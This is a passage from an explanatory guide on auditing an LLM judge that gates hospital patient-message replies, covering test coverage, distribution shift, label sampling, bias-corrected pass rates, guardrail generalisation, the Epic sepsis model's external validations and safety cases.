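Reweighting also requires two conditions, which Lu and colleagues state formally. First, every kind of real input must occur in the test. If the test contains no Spanish drafts, no weight can make them 13% of the total. Second, within each group, a case must have the same expected result in the test as in real use. A software change can break this second condition even when the patients stay the same, for example if a portal update cuts off long messages before the judge receives them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats changes in the population and changes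 in how a system produces a model's inputs as separate problems. In controlled experiments, it finds that modelling both generally gives better estimates of current performance.

### What the gap permits

Suppose the evidence covers 82% of messages, and 90% of the drafts for those messages are acceptable. Those messages contribute 0.82 × 0.90, or 73.8 percentage points, to the overall share of acceptable drafts. The other 18% could contribute between 0 and 18 points. Without further assumptions, the overall share therefore lies between 73.8% and 91.8%.

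The width of this range equals the uncovered share. Labelling a modest number of Spanish drafts would start to narrow this 18-point range, whereas labelling another 10,000 English drafts would only make the 90% figure more precise. If the reviewer distrusts the 20 child drafts and treats that group as uncovered too, the range widens to 63–93%.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital's 5% limit on bad replies among those sent unread. If the judge performs on the covered messages as it did in the test, it will pass about 6,888 of 8,200 drafts a week, of which 246 will be bad. If a manager ignores the scope statement and lets the judge decide on the other 1,800 as well, it could pass them all. The share of unread replies that are bad would then be 2.8% if all 1,800 are good and 23.5% if all are bad.

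Neither extreme is likely, but the limit between them can be calculated. If the judge passes the usual 84% of the 1,800 drafts that are in Spanish or include a photo, the hospital will send 8,400 replies unread and can tolerate 420 bad ones. That leaves room for 174 bad replies among the 1,512 that pass from these groups, or 11.5%. A manager who wants to include these groups has to argue that the actual rate will be lower, and currently has no data to support that.

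### Inputs that do not fall into obvious groups

The test seems to cover the 7,000 English messages about adults well, but those messages may differ from the test messages in ways that nobody thought to count, such as length or conversation history. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activity, perform poorly on long inputs and conversations of several turns. If the supplier tested the judge only on first messages, the results may poorly predict its accuracy on later ones, such as the fifth message in an argument about a prescription.

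Three methods can search for such differences without a list of groups:

| Method | Input | Output | Reading | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell test from real | Equal numbers of test and real messages | Its accuracy on messages held back from training | Near 50%, it found no difference; the further above, the larger the difference | A weak classifier misses real differences, and a good one may pick up trivial ones, such as the clinic's name |
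| Nearest-neighbour distance | Test and real messages, turned into lists of numbers | The distance from each real message to the closest test message | A distance well above those between test messages marks an unfamiliar message | Two messages that differ only by "not" may be very close together |
| Density estimate | The same lists of numbers | A score for how thickly test messages surround each real one | A score below a set threshold marks thin evidence | The score becomes unreliable with many numbers per message or few test messages |

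Lu and colleagues prove that the total variation between two datasets is at least 2 × (the classifier's accuracy − 0.5). Total variation is the largest gap, over every possible group of inputs, between the group's share of one dataset and its share of the other. With the driving software unchanged, their classifier told two weeks in the same region apart with 53.3% accuracy, which implies a gap of at least 6.7 percentage points. For two regions in the same week, its accuracy was 66.5%, which implies a gap of at least 33 points. Road tests in one region were therefore a much weaker guide to another region than to the following week.

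This bound is subject to sampling error, so a small study needs a margin around it. The usual problem of checking one model with another doesn't arise here, because the reviewer knows which dataset each message came from and can check every answer the classifier gives.

At the hospital, messages about children, Spanish messages and photos are more common in real use than in the test by 8, 13 and 5 points, so the four known groups already create a gap of 26 points. A classifier could reach 63% accuracy from those groups alone. To learn anything new, the reviewer should run it only on English messages about adults. This requires the text of the supplier's test messages, so the hospital has to ask for it or have the supplier run the comparison.

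High classifier accuracy shows that the datasets differ, but not where. To find out, Lu and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over each driving scenario's nearest neighbours and looked for clusters that came disproportionately from one week. They found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. After they reweighted those clusters, the first week's figures for uncomfortable driving predicted those of two later weeks to within 1%.

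However, finding the clusters depended on how many numbers the researchers used to represent each scenario. With 64, the method found them. With 128 it found none, and with 10 it found fragments that barely overlapped the original clusters, although the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone whose nearest-neighbour search finds nothing should try other settings before concluding that no clusters exist.

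Density estimates can be similarly unreliable. Christensen and colleagues' method for drawing a domain around recorded cases did well on simple two-dimensional shapes. On a sparse five-dimensional shape, its overlap with the true region reached 59% with one width setting but never exceeded 3% with another. On recorded aircraft encounters, with a threshold meant to exclude only 10% of similar cases, it accepted 59% of the sampled points inside one system's known domain and 46% inside another's. This happened because much of each domain was missing from the recordings.

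All three methods end with a person reading the messages they single out. If a clinician notices that most of these messages are about home blood pressure readings, for example, that topic becomes a new row in the coverage table.

Even a correct finding of "no difference" can coexist with poor coverage. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes the case where test and real inputs follow the same distribution, but it includes so many rare situations that any test of practical size misses most of them. The paper builds on the Good–Turing estimate, a classic formula for the chance that the next item is of a kind nobody has seen yet:

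chance of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ items in the sample

Suppose clinicians sort the 480 adult drafts by the patient's reason for writing, and 48 reasons occur only once. Then about 10% of similar messages, or 700 a week, would be written for a reason absent from the test. This estimate depends on how finely the clinicians sort, so they should separate two reasons only when the judge would need different knowledge to assess the replies.

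A more ambitious approach is to estimate the evaluator's accuracy on real inputs without labelling them. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to predict whether a classifier's answer is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. It applies this model to both the test data and the user's data, then uses a statistical test to check whether estimated accuracy is lower on the user's data by more than an agreed margin. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". On a set of satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%.

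The weak point is that the link between confidence and correctness must hold on the new data. Pouget and colleagues say that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the new data differ. One reasonable assumption is that the new data consist of subgroups of the old. That might be true of English messages about blood pressure, but it can't be true of Spanish messages if the old data contain none. A judge may also be just as confident in a language it handles badly.

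### When the right answer changes

Everything above concerns changes in the inputs, known as covariate shift. The correct answer for the same input can also change, which is called concept shift. Suppose new guidance shortens the fast before a certain blood test from twelve hours to eight. Patients send the same messages and the LLM writes the same drafts, but a reply telling patients to fast for twelve hours is no longer acceptable. Comparing inputs won't detect this because the messages haven't changed.

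Better statistics can't solve this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that nobody can detect concept shift in new data without labels, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) limits detection to shifts that also change the inputs. Solozobov demonstrated the point on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. He changed which outcomes counted as correct but left the loans' features alone, and the readings from his four monitors did not change at all. None of the monitors used the outcomes, so they could not have responded. The experiment therefore confirms the logic but doesn't show how often such changes happen.

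The opposite mistake is to treat every change in the inputs as harmful. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every test for drift gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. The hospital needs someone to tell the reviewer when medical guidance changes, and clinicians to regularly label new drafts.

### Proving coverage in aviation

Aviation engineers have gone furthest in making coverage provable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but has not prescribed a method. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and applies it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

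The researchers divided each of five variables into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then left out the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. That left 192,000 combinations, from 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 60 for the seconds until the closest approach.

Then they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can close about 533 feet in ten seconds. A near miss means passing within 100 feet, so with ten seconds left, any gap above 633 feet is safe. They also removed cases in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, a reduction of 60.2%.

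The existing simulations, with 1.97 million rows of data, covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its spread. The program also lists every uncovered combination, and engineers can turn each one into a new simulation.

Stefani and colleagues say the 60% reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. That follows from the physics, but only for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. If the other aircraft can climb too, engineers have to put that variable back and widen the altitude limit. A bin also counts as covered after a single test, whether or not the system gave the right advice.

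The group's later study, on coverage-driven verification, asks whether the data also occur in the right proportions. For each variable, Stefani and colleagues compare the data with a target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match:

divergence = sum over bins of target share × ln(target share ÷ data share)

The altitude data filled 89.65% of the bins, but its mismatch score was 1.04, far above the researchers' failure threshold of 0.5. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spread over 2,800 feet either way. The researchers had assumed that target, and they acknowledge that real encounters probably do cluster near small altitude differences, so the failure may be partly due to the target. The same data counted as "good" on Cramér's V, a second measure of the mismatch.

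They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. It rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly, because with nearly two million rows even tiny deviations are statistically significant. A hospital with years of messages would have the same problem, so it should check how large a difference is before testing its significance.

The explicit list of gaps is the most useful idea for text systems. A reviewer could list every combination of language, age group, presence of a photo, and whether the message opens or continues a conversation. The supplier's English drafts without photos can cover at most four of the 16 combinations. As in the aviation study, the reviewer should remove a combination only if it cannot occur or cannot do harm.

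The VerticalCAS proof doesn't transfer to written messages. The method needs variables with a natural order, and Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical ones, such as the language a message is in. No physical law rules out combinations of words, as the laws of motion do for aircraft states. Above all, two aircraft encounters in the same narrow bin are physically alike, whereas two English messages from adults may have nothing else in common, so one test per combination would be nearly worthless.

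The divergence can be used here with some care. For the hospital's two English groups it is about 0.09, which is "good" on the aviation scale, even though the children's row is based on only 20 drafts. When all four groups are included, the two empty rows make the formula divide by zero. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving empty bins a share of one in a million, which would produce a score of about 2.0 here, whereas a share of one in a thousand would produce 0.7. The coverage table is easier to interpret than either number.

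### When a rare group carries most of the harm

Bin coverage counts every combination once, however rare, but measures based on shares or random samples give common inputs the most weight. Pai writes the usual definition of a failure rate as the sum of the frequencies of all inputs that a model gets wrong, which also gives common inputs the most weight. Aviation authorities compensate by lowering the permitted failure rate with each step in severity. A failure that only slightly reduces safety margins may occur up to once in a thousand flight hours.

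A hospital can make a similar correction by multiplying each group's frequency by its error rate and by the harm of an error. Take the 20 weekly messages from chemotherapy patients with a fever. They are in English, concern adults and have no photo, so they meet every input condition in the scope statement. Suppose the system sends a bad reply to 3% of all messages, including these, and clinicians judge a bad reply here to be as harmful as 1,000 ordinary ones:

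| Messages | Number a week | Bad replies a week | Harm of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy and fever | 20 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 |
| All others | 9,980 | 299.4 | 1 | 299 |

Two-thirds of the harm comes from 0.2% of the messages. A test could cover the other 99.8% perfectly and still miss most of the harm the hospital is worried about. The factor of 1,000 is a judgment that clinicians will disagree about, but even with a factor of 100, these 20 messages would account for a sixth of the total harm.

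The reviewer should therefore ask clinicians, and search incident reports, for groups in which a bad reply could kill or permanently injure someone. Each group should have its own row in the coverage table and its own minimum number of test cases, however rare it is. Until those cases exist, a clinician should read the draft replies for that group. This is easy to arrange for chemotherapy patients, because a program can identify them from the medication list and send all their messages to a nurse, even those that don't mention a fever.

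## Measuring the evaluator on labelled local cases

The supplier tested no Spanish drafts, so nobody knows how often the invented hospital's gate judge would stop an unacceptable one. To measure this, the reviewer and clinicians have to work together: clinicians label a sample of the hospital's own drafts, and the reviewer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. They have to do the same for English drafts, because the supplier's 50 unacceptable drafts are too few to show whether the hospital meets its 5% limit.

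### Drawing and labelling the sample

The reviewer draws a separate random sample for each row of the coverage table, because a single random sample of 500 drafts would contain only about 65 in Spanish. If a fifth of those were unacceptable, the reviewer would have only 13 cases for estimating specificity. The reviewer draws the samples before the judge sorts the drafts, so that they include both drafts the judge passes and drafts it refers. The judge then runs on the samples with the version, prompt and pass mark that the hospital intends to use.

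Before labelling, the clinicians agree in writing on what makes a draft unacceptable, since a vague definition would weaken construct validity. Two of them independently label each unedited LLM draft. Neither sees the judge's verdict, because people tend to agree with a model's label more when they have seen it.

A third clinician settles disagreements, and the reviewer keeps the two original labels. Even a few labelling errors can distort the measured specificity, because acceptable drafts greatly outnumber unacceptable ones. Suppose the clinicians wrongly label 2% of acceptable drafts as unacceptable. Among 1,000 English drafts, 18 acceptable ones would be counted with the 100 unacceptable ones, and the judge would correctly pass about 16 of the 18. The reviewer would then measure a specificity of 0.61 instead of 0.70 and wrongly attribute the difference to the judge.

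If some disagreements are hard to settle, the reviewer can calculate the results twice, counting the disputed drafts first as acceptable and then as unacceptable. If the judge meets the limit both times, the dispute doesn't affect the decision.

The reviewer then calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each stratum. If the hospital responds by moving the judge's pass mark, it needs a fresh sample to test the new mark, because the sample used in choosing it will probably make it look more accurate than it is.

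### Why reviewing rejected drafts is not enough

The hospital already has a source of labels that takes less extra work, because clinicians read every draft that the gate refers to them. Counting how many of those drafts were really bad shows only how often a referral is justified. It misses the bad drafts that the judge passed, because those were never referred.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. The table uses the supplier's rates for English. For Spanish, it assumes that 80% of drafts are acceptable and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 but a specificity of only 0.40.

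| Out of 1,000 drafts | English | Spanish (supposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 810 | 720 |
| Acceptable, referred | 90 | 80 |
| Unacceptable, passed | 30 | 120 |
| Unacceptable, referred | 70 | 80 |
| All passed | 840 | 840 |
| Unacceptable share of those passed | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Unacceptable share of those referred | 44% | 50% |

The judge misses 60% of bad Spanish drafts and 30% of bad English ones. A clinician who saw only the drafts it referred, however many, would think it slightly better in Spanish, where half of its referrals are justified.

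A dashboard of pass rates wouldn't show the problem either, because the pass rate is 84% in both languages. If the hospital let the gate decide on its 1,300 Spanish messages a week, it would send 1,092 replies unread, and 156 of them would be bad.

The hospital could also meet its overall error limit while sending Spanish-speaking patients a bad reply one time in seven. If drafts for messages with photos did as well as those for English messages, the hospital would send 417 bad replies among 8,400 unread ones each week, or just under 5%. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately.

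### Correcting a raw pass rate

Once someone has measured a judge's two error rates, they can use them to estimate how many drafts are acceptable in a batch that no person has read. The judge passes most of the acceptable drafts and some of the unacceptable ones, so:

pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

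pass rate = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share, with *p* as the pass rate, gives the correction:

true share = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English drafts, this is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 90%. For Spanish drafts, it is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 80%. Because the two pass rates are identical, applying the English error rates to the Spanish pass rate would also give 90%. The correction would then raise the Spanish figure from 84%, which was already too high, to 90%.

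Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges because people often report the raw pass rate as if it were the true share. The raw rate can be too high or too low. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, for example, it is too high when fewer than 75% of items are acceptable and too low when more than 75% are.

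The formula works only if the judge's verdicts contain some information. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad drafts at the same rate and the denominator is zero. If they add up to only slightly more than 1, the formula magnifies small errors. For Spanish, the denominator is 0.30, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of more than three points in the estimated share.

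### How many labels are enough

The supplier's specificity of 0.70 comes from only 50 unacceptable drafts, and another 50 could easily have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For an observed share *x* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of:

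(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 35 out of 50, the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.81. If the true specificity were at the lower end and 90% of drafts were still acceptable, about 5.1% of the English replies sent unread would be bad, which is over the hospital's limit. At the upper end, 2.3% would be bad.

The reviewer can check this without holding anything fixed by looking only at the drafts that the judge passed. The judge passed 420 drafts in the supplier's test, and 15 of them were unacceptable. The Wilson interval for that share is 2.2% to 5.8%, which also extends past 5%. The hospital's best estimate for English is well within the limit, but the test is too small to rule out a breach.

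The number of labels to collect depends on what the hospital wants to know. To estimate a share near one half to within *d* either way, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ *d*²

For *d* = 0.10, this gives about 96 drafts. All of them must be unacceptable, because specificity is measured only on unacceptable drafts. If a fifth of Spanish drafts are unacceptable, clinicians have to label about 480 to find 96. At two minutes a draft and two clinicians per draft, that takes 32 clinician-hours. Under the scope statement, Spanish drafts already go to clinicians, so part of this work isn't extra.

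If a tenth of the drafts are unacceptable, the hospital would need to label 960 to find 96 unacceptable ones. Since it doesn't know the share in advance, it can label in batches and stop when it has 96. This doesn't bias the specificity estimate, because the decision to stop depends on the clinicians' labels, not the judge's verdicts.

A hospital that only wants to know whether the gate is good enough may need far fewer labelled drafts. If 80% of Spanish drafts are acceptable and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity must be about 0.81 to stay within the 5% limit. Suppose clinicians label about 125 drafts and find 25 unacceptable, of which the judge stopped ten. The Wilson interval for its specificity would be 0.23 to 0.59, entirely below 0.81. The hospital could then stop labelling and keep sending Spanish drafts to clinicians.

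### When nobody has seen a failure

If a supplier reports that its judge has never missed a dangerous draft, the reviewer should ask how many dangerous drafts the test included. If the judge misses a share *f* of dangerous drafts, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. When a test of *n* dangerous drafts finds no misses, this is the upper limit on the judge's miss rate with 95% confidence.

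In the main study by Usami and colleagues, for example, each of the two models judged 102 pairs of identical answers under neutral instructions and never preferred one copy to the other. The exact upper limit on the rate of such preferences was 2.9% for each model, the same figure the rule of three gives. The rule overstates the limit for very small tests. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Even at 26%, a judge that caught all ten dangerous drafts in a test might miss a quarter of dangerous drafts overall.

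This is a serious problem for rare groups. The hospital gets about 20 messages a week from chemotherapy patients with a fever, and the judge might pass 17 of the drafts. If clinicians read 60 passed drafts, about four weeks' worth, and found no bad ones, they could claim that at most 5% are bad, which is the hospital's general limit but far too lenient for these patients. To claim at most one in a thousand, they would need to read 3,000 passed drafts and find no bad ones. That would take more than three years, so a clinician should keep reading these drafts.

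### When to use the judge for measurement at all

A corrected share is uncertain for two reasons, because the batch is only a sample of messages and because the error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines them. With *a* for the estimated true share, *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity, *n* for the unread drafts in the batch, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the labelled acceptable and unacceptable drafts, the variance is approximately:

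(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *a*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Judging more drafts shrinks only the first term, so it can't make up for a small set of labels. In 10,000 simulated tests with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of that share. Lee and colleagues found that a slightly adjusted version of the corrected interval, calculated with 200 labelled cases, contained the true share about 95% of the time.

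However, the corrected interval can be wide. The researchers also tried GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models replied better. For six models, the correction removed most of the bias in the estimated share of wins, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

If the hospital's clinicians are going to label 500 drafts anyway, they could take them from the batch in question and count the acceptable ones without using the judge. If 90% are acceptable, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Using 500 existing labels to correct the judge's pass rate on a huge new batch gives a margin of about 4.7 points, so the simple count is clearly better with a judge this weak.

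Under the paper's formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before the correction can beat a direct count, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are acceptable. When 90% are acceptable, it needs about 93%. None of seven recent judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The correction's main attraction is that the hospital can reuse old labels on new batches if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

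### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use cheap verdicts without trusting them. Clinicians label a random sample of the batch, and the judge gives a verdict on every draft. Counting "acceptable" and "pass" as 1 and the alternatives as 0, the estimate is:

judge's pass rate on the whole batch + average of (clinicians' label − judge's verdict) in the sample

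Suppose the judge passes 82% of a week's English drafts. In a random sample of 200 of them, clinicians accept 90% and the judge passes 84%. The judge's pass rate in the sample is six points below theirs, so the estimated clinician acceptance rate for the whole week is 82 + 6, or 88%.

This can be worse than ignoring the judge, because its mistakes add noise. At the supplier's error rates, the difference between label and verdict has a variance of 0.116, while the labels alone have a variance of 0.09. A refined version called PPI++ avoids this by deciding how much weight *λ* the verdicts deserve:

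share accepted in the sample + *λ* × (pass rate on the batch − pass rate in the sample)

For the hospital's English drafts the best weight is about 0.4, so the estimate becomes 90 + 0.4 × (82 − 84), or 89.2%. As the judge gets worse, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the clinicians' own count. With this judge, 200 labels are about as informative as 260 would be alone. At the error rates assumed for Spanish, they would be only as informative as about 224. These gains are modest, but the hospital already has the judge's verdicts, so using them takes almost no extra work.

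### Why old labels may not suit a new model

Suppose the supplier replaces the drafting LLM and the hospital wants to evaluate the new one with the labels it already has. Whether this works depends on what has changed. In both cases below, clinicians accepted 90% of the old labelled drafts and the judge passed 84%.

| | Worse drafts, same judge error rates | New LLM with subtler errors |
|---|---|---|
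| True acceptable share | 70% | 88% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 86% |
| Correction formula | 70% | 94% |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | 78% | 92% |
| PPI++ | 85% | 91% |

Lee and colleagues address the case on the left. They argue that the same judge with the same prompt should treat good and bad answers much as before, even when the proportion of good ones changes. If so, the correction formula remains accurate, while methods that rely on the old proportion become inaccurate. Their simulations confirm this, but assume that the judge's error rates stay the same.

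Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when they don't. In the case on the right, the new LLM is worse than the old one, but the judge passes more of its drafts. The correction makes the mistake larger, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity is Youden's J, which Fiedler uses to measure a judge's quality.

He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Gemma was the more accurate model by 4.8 percentage points.

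| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Shared labels would have led to false confidence that the worse model was far ahead. Separate labels removed that confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead by a factor of three, and its interval excluded the true value. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had a much lower J on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral's similar results suggest that a judge's leniency towards its own model family isn't the whole explanation.

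Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals, before using one set of labels for both. A difference clearly above or below zero is a reason not to share labels, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, both judges' intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points.

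His case study covers two models and two main subjects, so it can't establish how often such reversals happen. It agrees with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger models, and together they give good reason for caution. Anyone who reports a corrected figure should also name the method, give the number of labels and explain what the interval covers. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the best result.

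The hospital's clinicians should therefore label new drafts whenever the drafting LLM changes. PPI++ is a sensible default when there are fresh labels from the current batch. The correction formula is better suited to tracking the same LLM over time, with occasional checks that the judge's error rates have not changed.

### Guardrails on unfamiliar data

An evaluator's performance also changes on data from another source. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained a guardrail separately on each of three public datasets of safe and unsafe prompts, then tested each version on all three. It reports F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe prompts that a guardrail flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

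| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The fair comparison is within each column, because some test sets are harder than others and F1 also depends on how many prompts are unsafe. In every column, the version trained on that dataset did best, by between 5 and 16 points. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents an older and much smaller guardrail, designed to highlight the words behind each decision, with a similar pattern of results. The guardrail's largest version scored 78.6 on ToxicChat after training on that dataset, and 70.0 or 61.7 after training on one of the others.

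Some of the gap may come from differences in what each dataset counts as unsafe. That wouldn't reassure a buyer, whose own definition may differ from all three. Training on more sources doesn't necessarily close the gap either. GuardReasoner-8B, a rival guardrail, was trained on data from all three sources but scored only 74.8 on ToxicChat.

A good score on familiar data also gives little idea of how well a guardrail will perform on other data. Islam and colleagues trained guardrails on AEGIS2.0 using different methods. Two of them scored 83.9 and 83.6 on that dataset, but 71.5 and 58.7 on ToxicChat. A buyer who saw only the AEGIS2.0 scores would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. The hospital's supplier quotes a score from a public set of unsafe chat messages, which is similarly weak evidence of how its guardrail will perform on medical drafts.

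### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a local test contradicting a supplier's figures involves Epic's model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes from the hospital's records.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged only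 a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged developed it.

The disagreement was partly about how to label sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so treatment that a doctor had already started may have triggered some of its warnings.

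Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 validations of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an isolated case. Nine of the validations came from a single study of different hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But a supplier's figures aren't always too optimistic. For Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

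The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests COVID-19 as a possible cause, though it notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward.

Epic released a second version in 2022, a different kind of model that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. That range roughly matches or exceeds the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

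A hospital can't choose its alert threshold from the AUROC alone, even if the AUROC is good. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, although each had adapted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Even at the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the site.

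The choice of ground truth still affects the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at nine hospitals in and near Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. On the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

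Under the definition used to train the model, the figure was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Much of the model's apparent performance may therefore have come from distinguishing those people from patients who were ill enough to stay.

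Results also depend on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version of the model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one, when each score counts separately. A hospital comparing two validations therefore has to check that both counted the same thing.

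In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in real time and that more than 100 were still using the original.

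## Arguing in a safety case that the reliance is justified

The audit of the invented hospital's gate judge produced counts, conditions and a list of gaps. The managers must still decide whether the judge may release replies that no clinician has read. A safety case sets out the reasoning for such a decision so that others can check it.

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that they worked well there because engineers built those systems to precise specifications and understood how the parts behaved, so a finished case largely held until the next design change. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier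 may update a model without telling the organisations that use it. A safety case for an AI system therefore needs more frequent revision.

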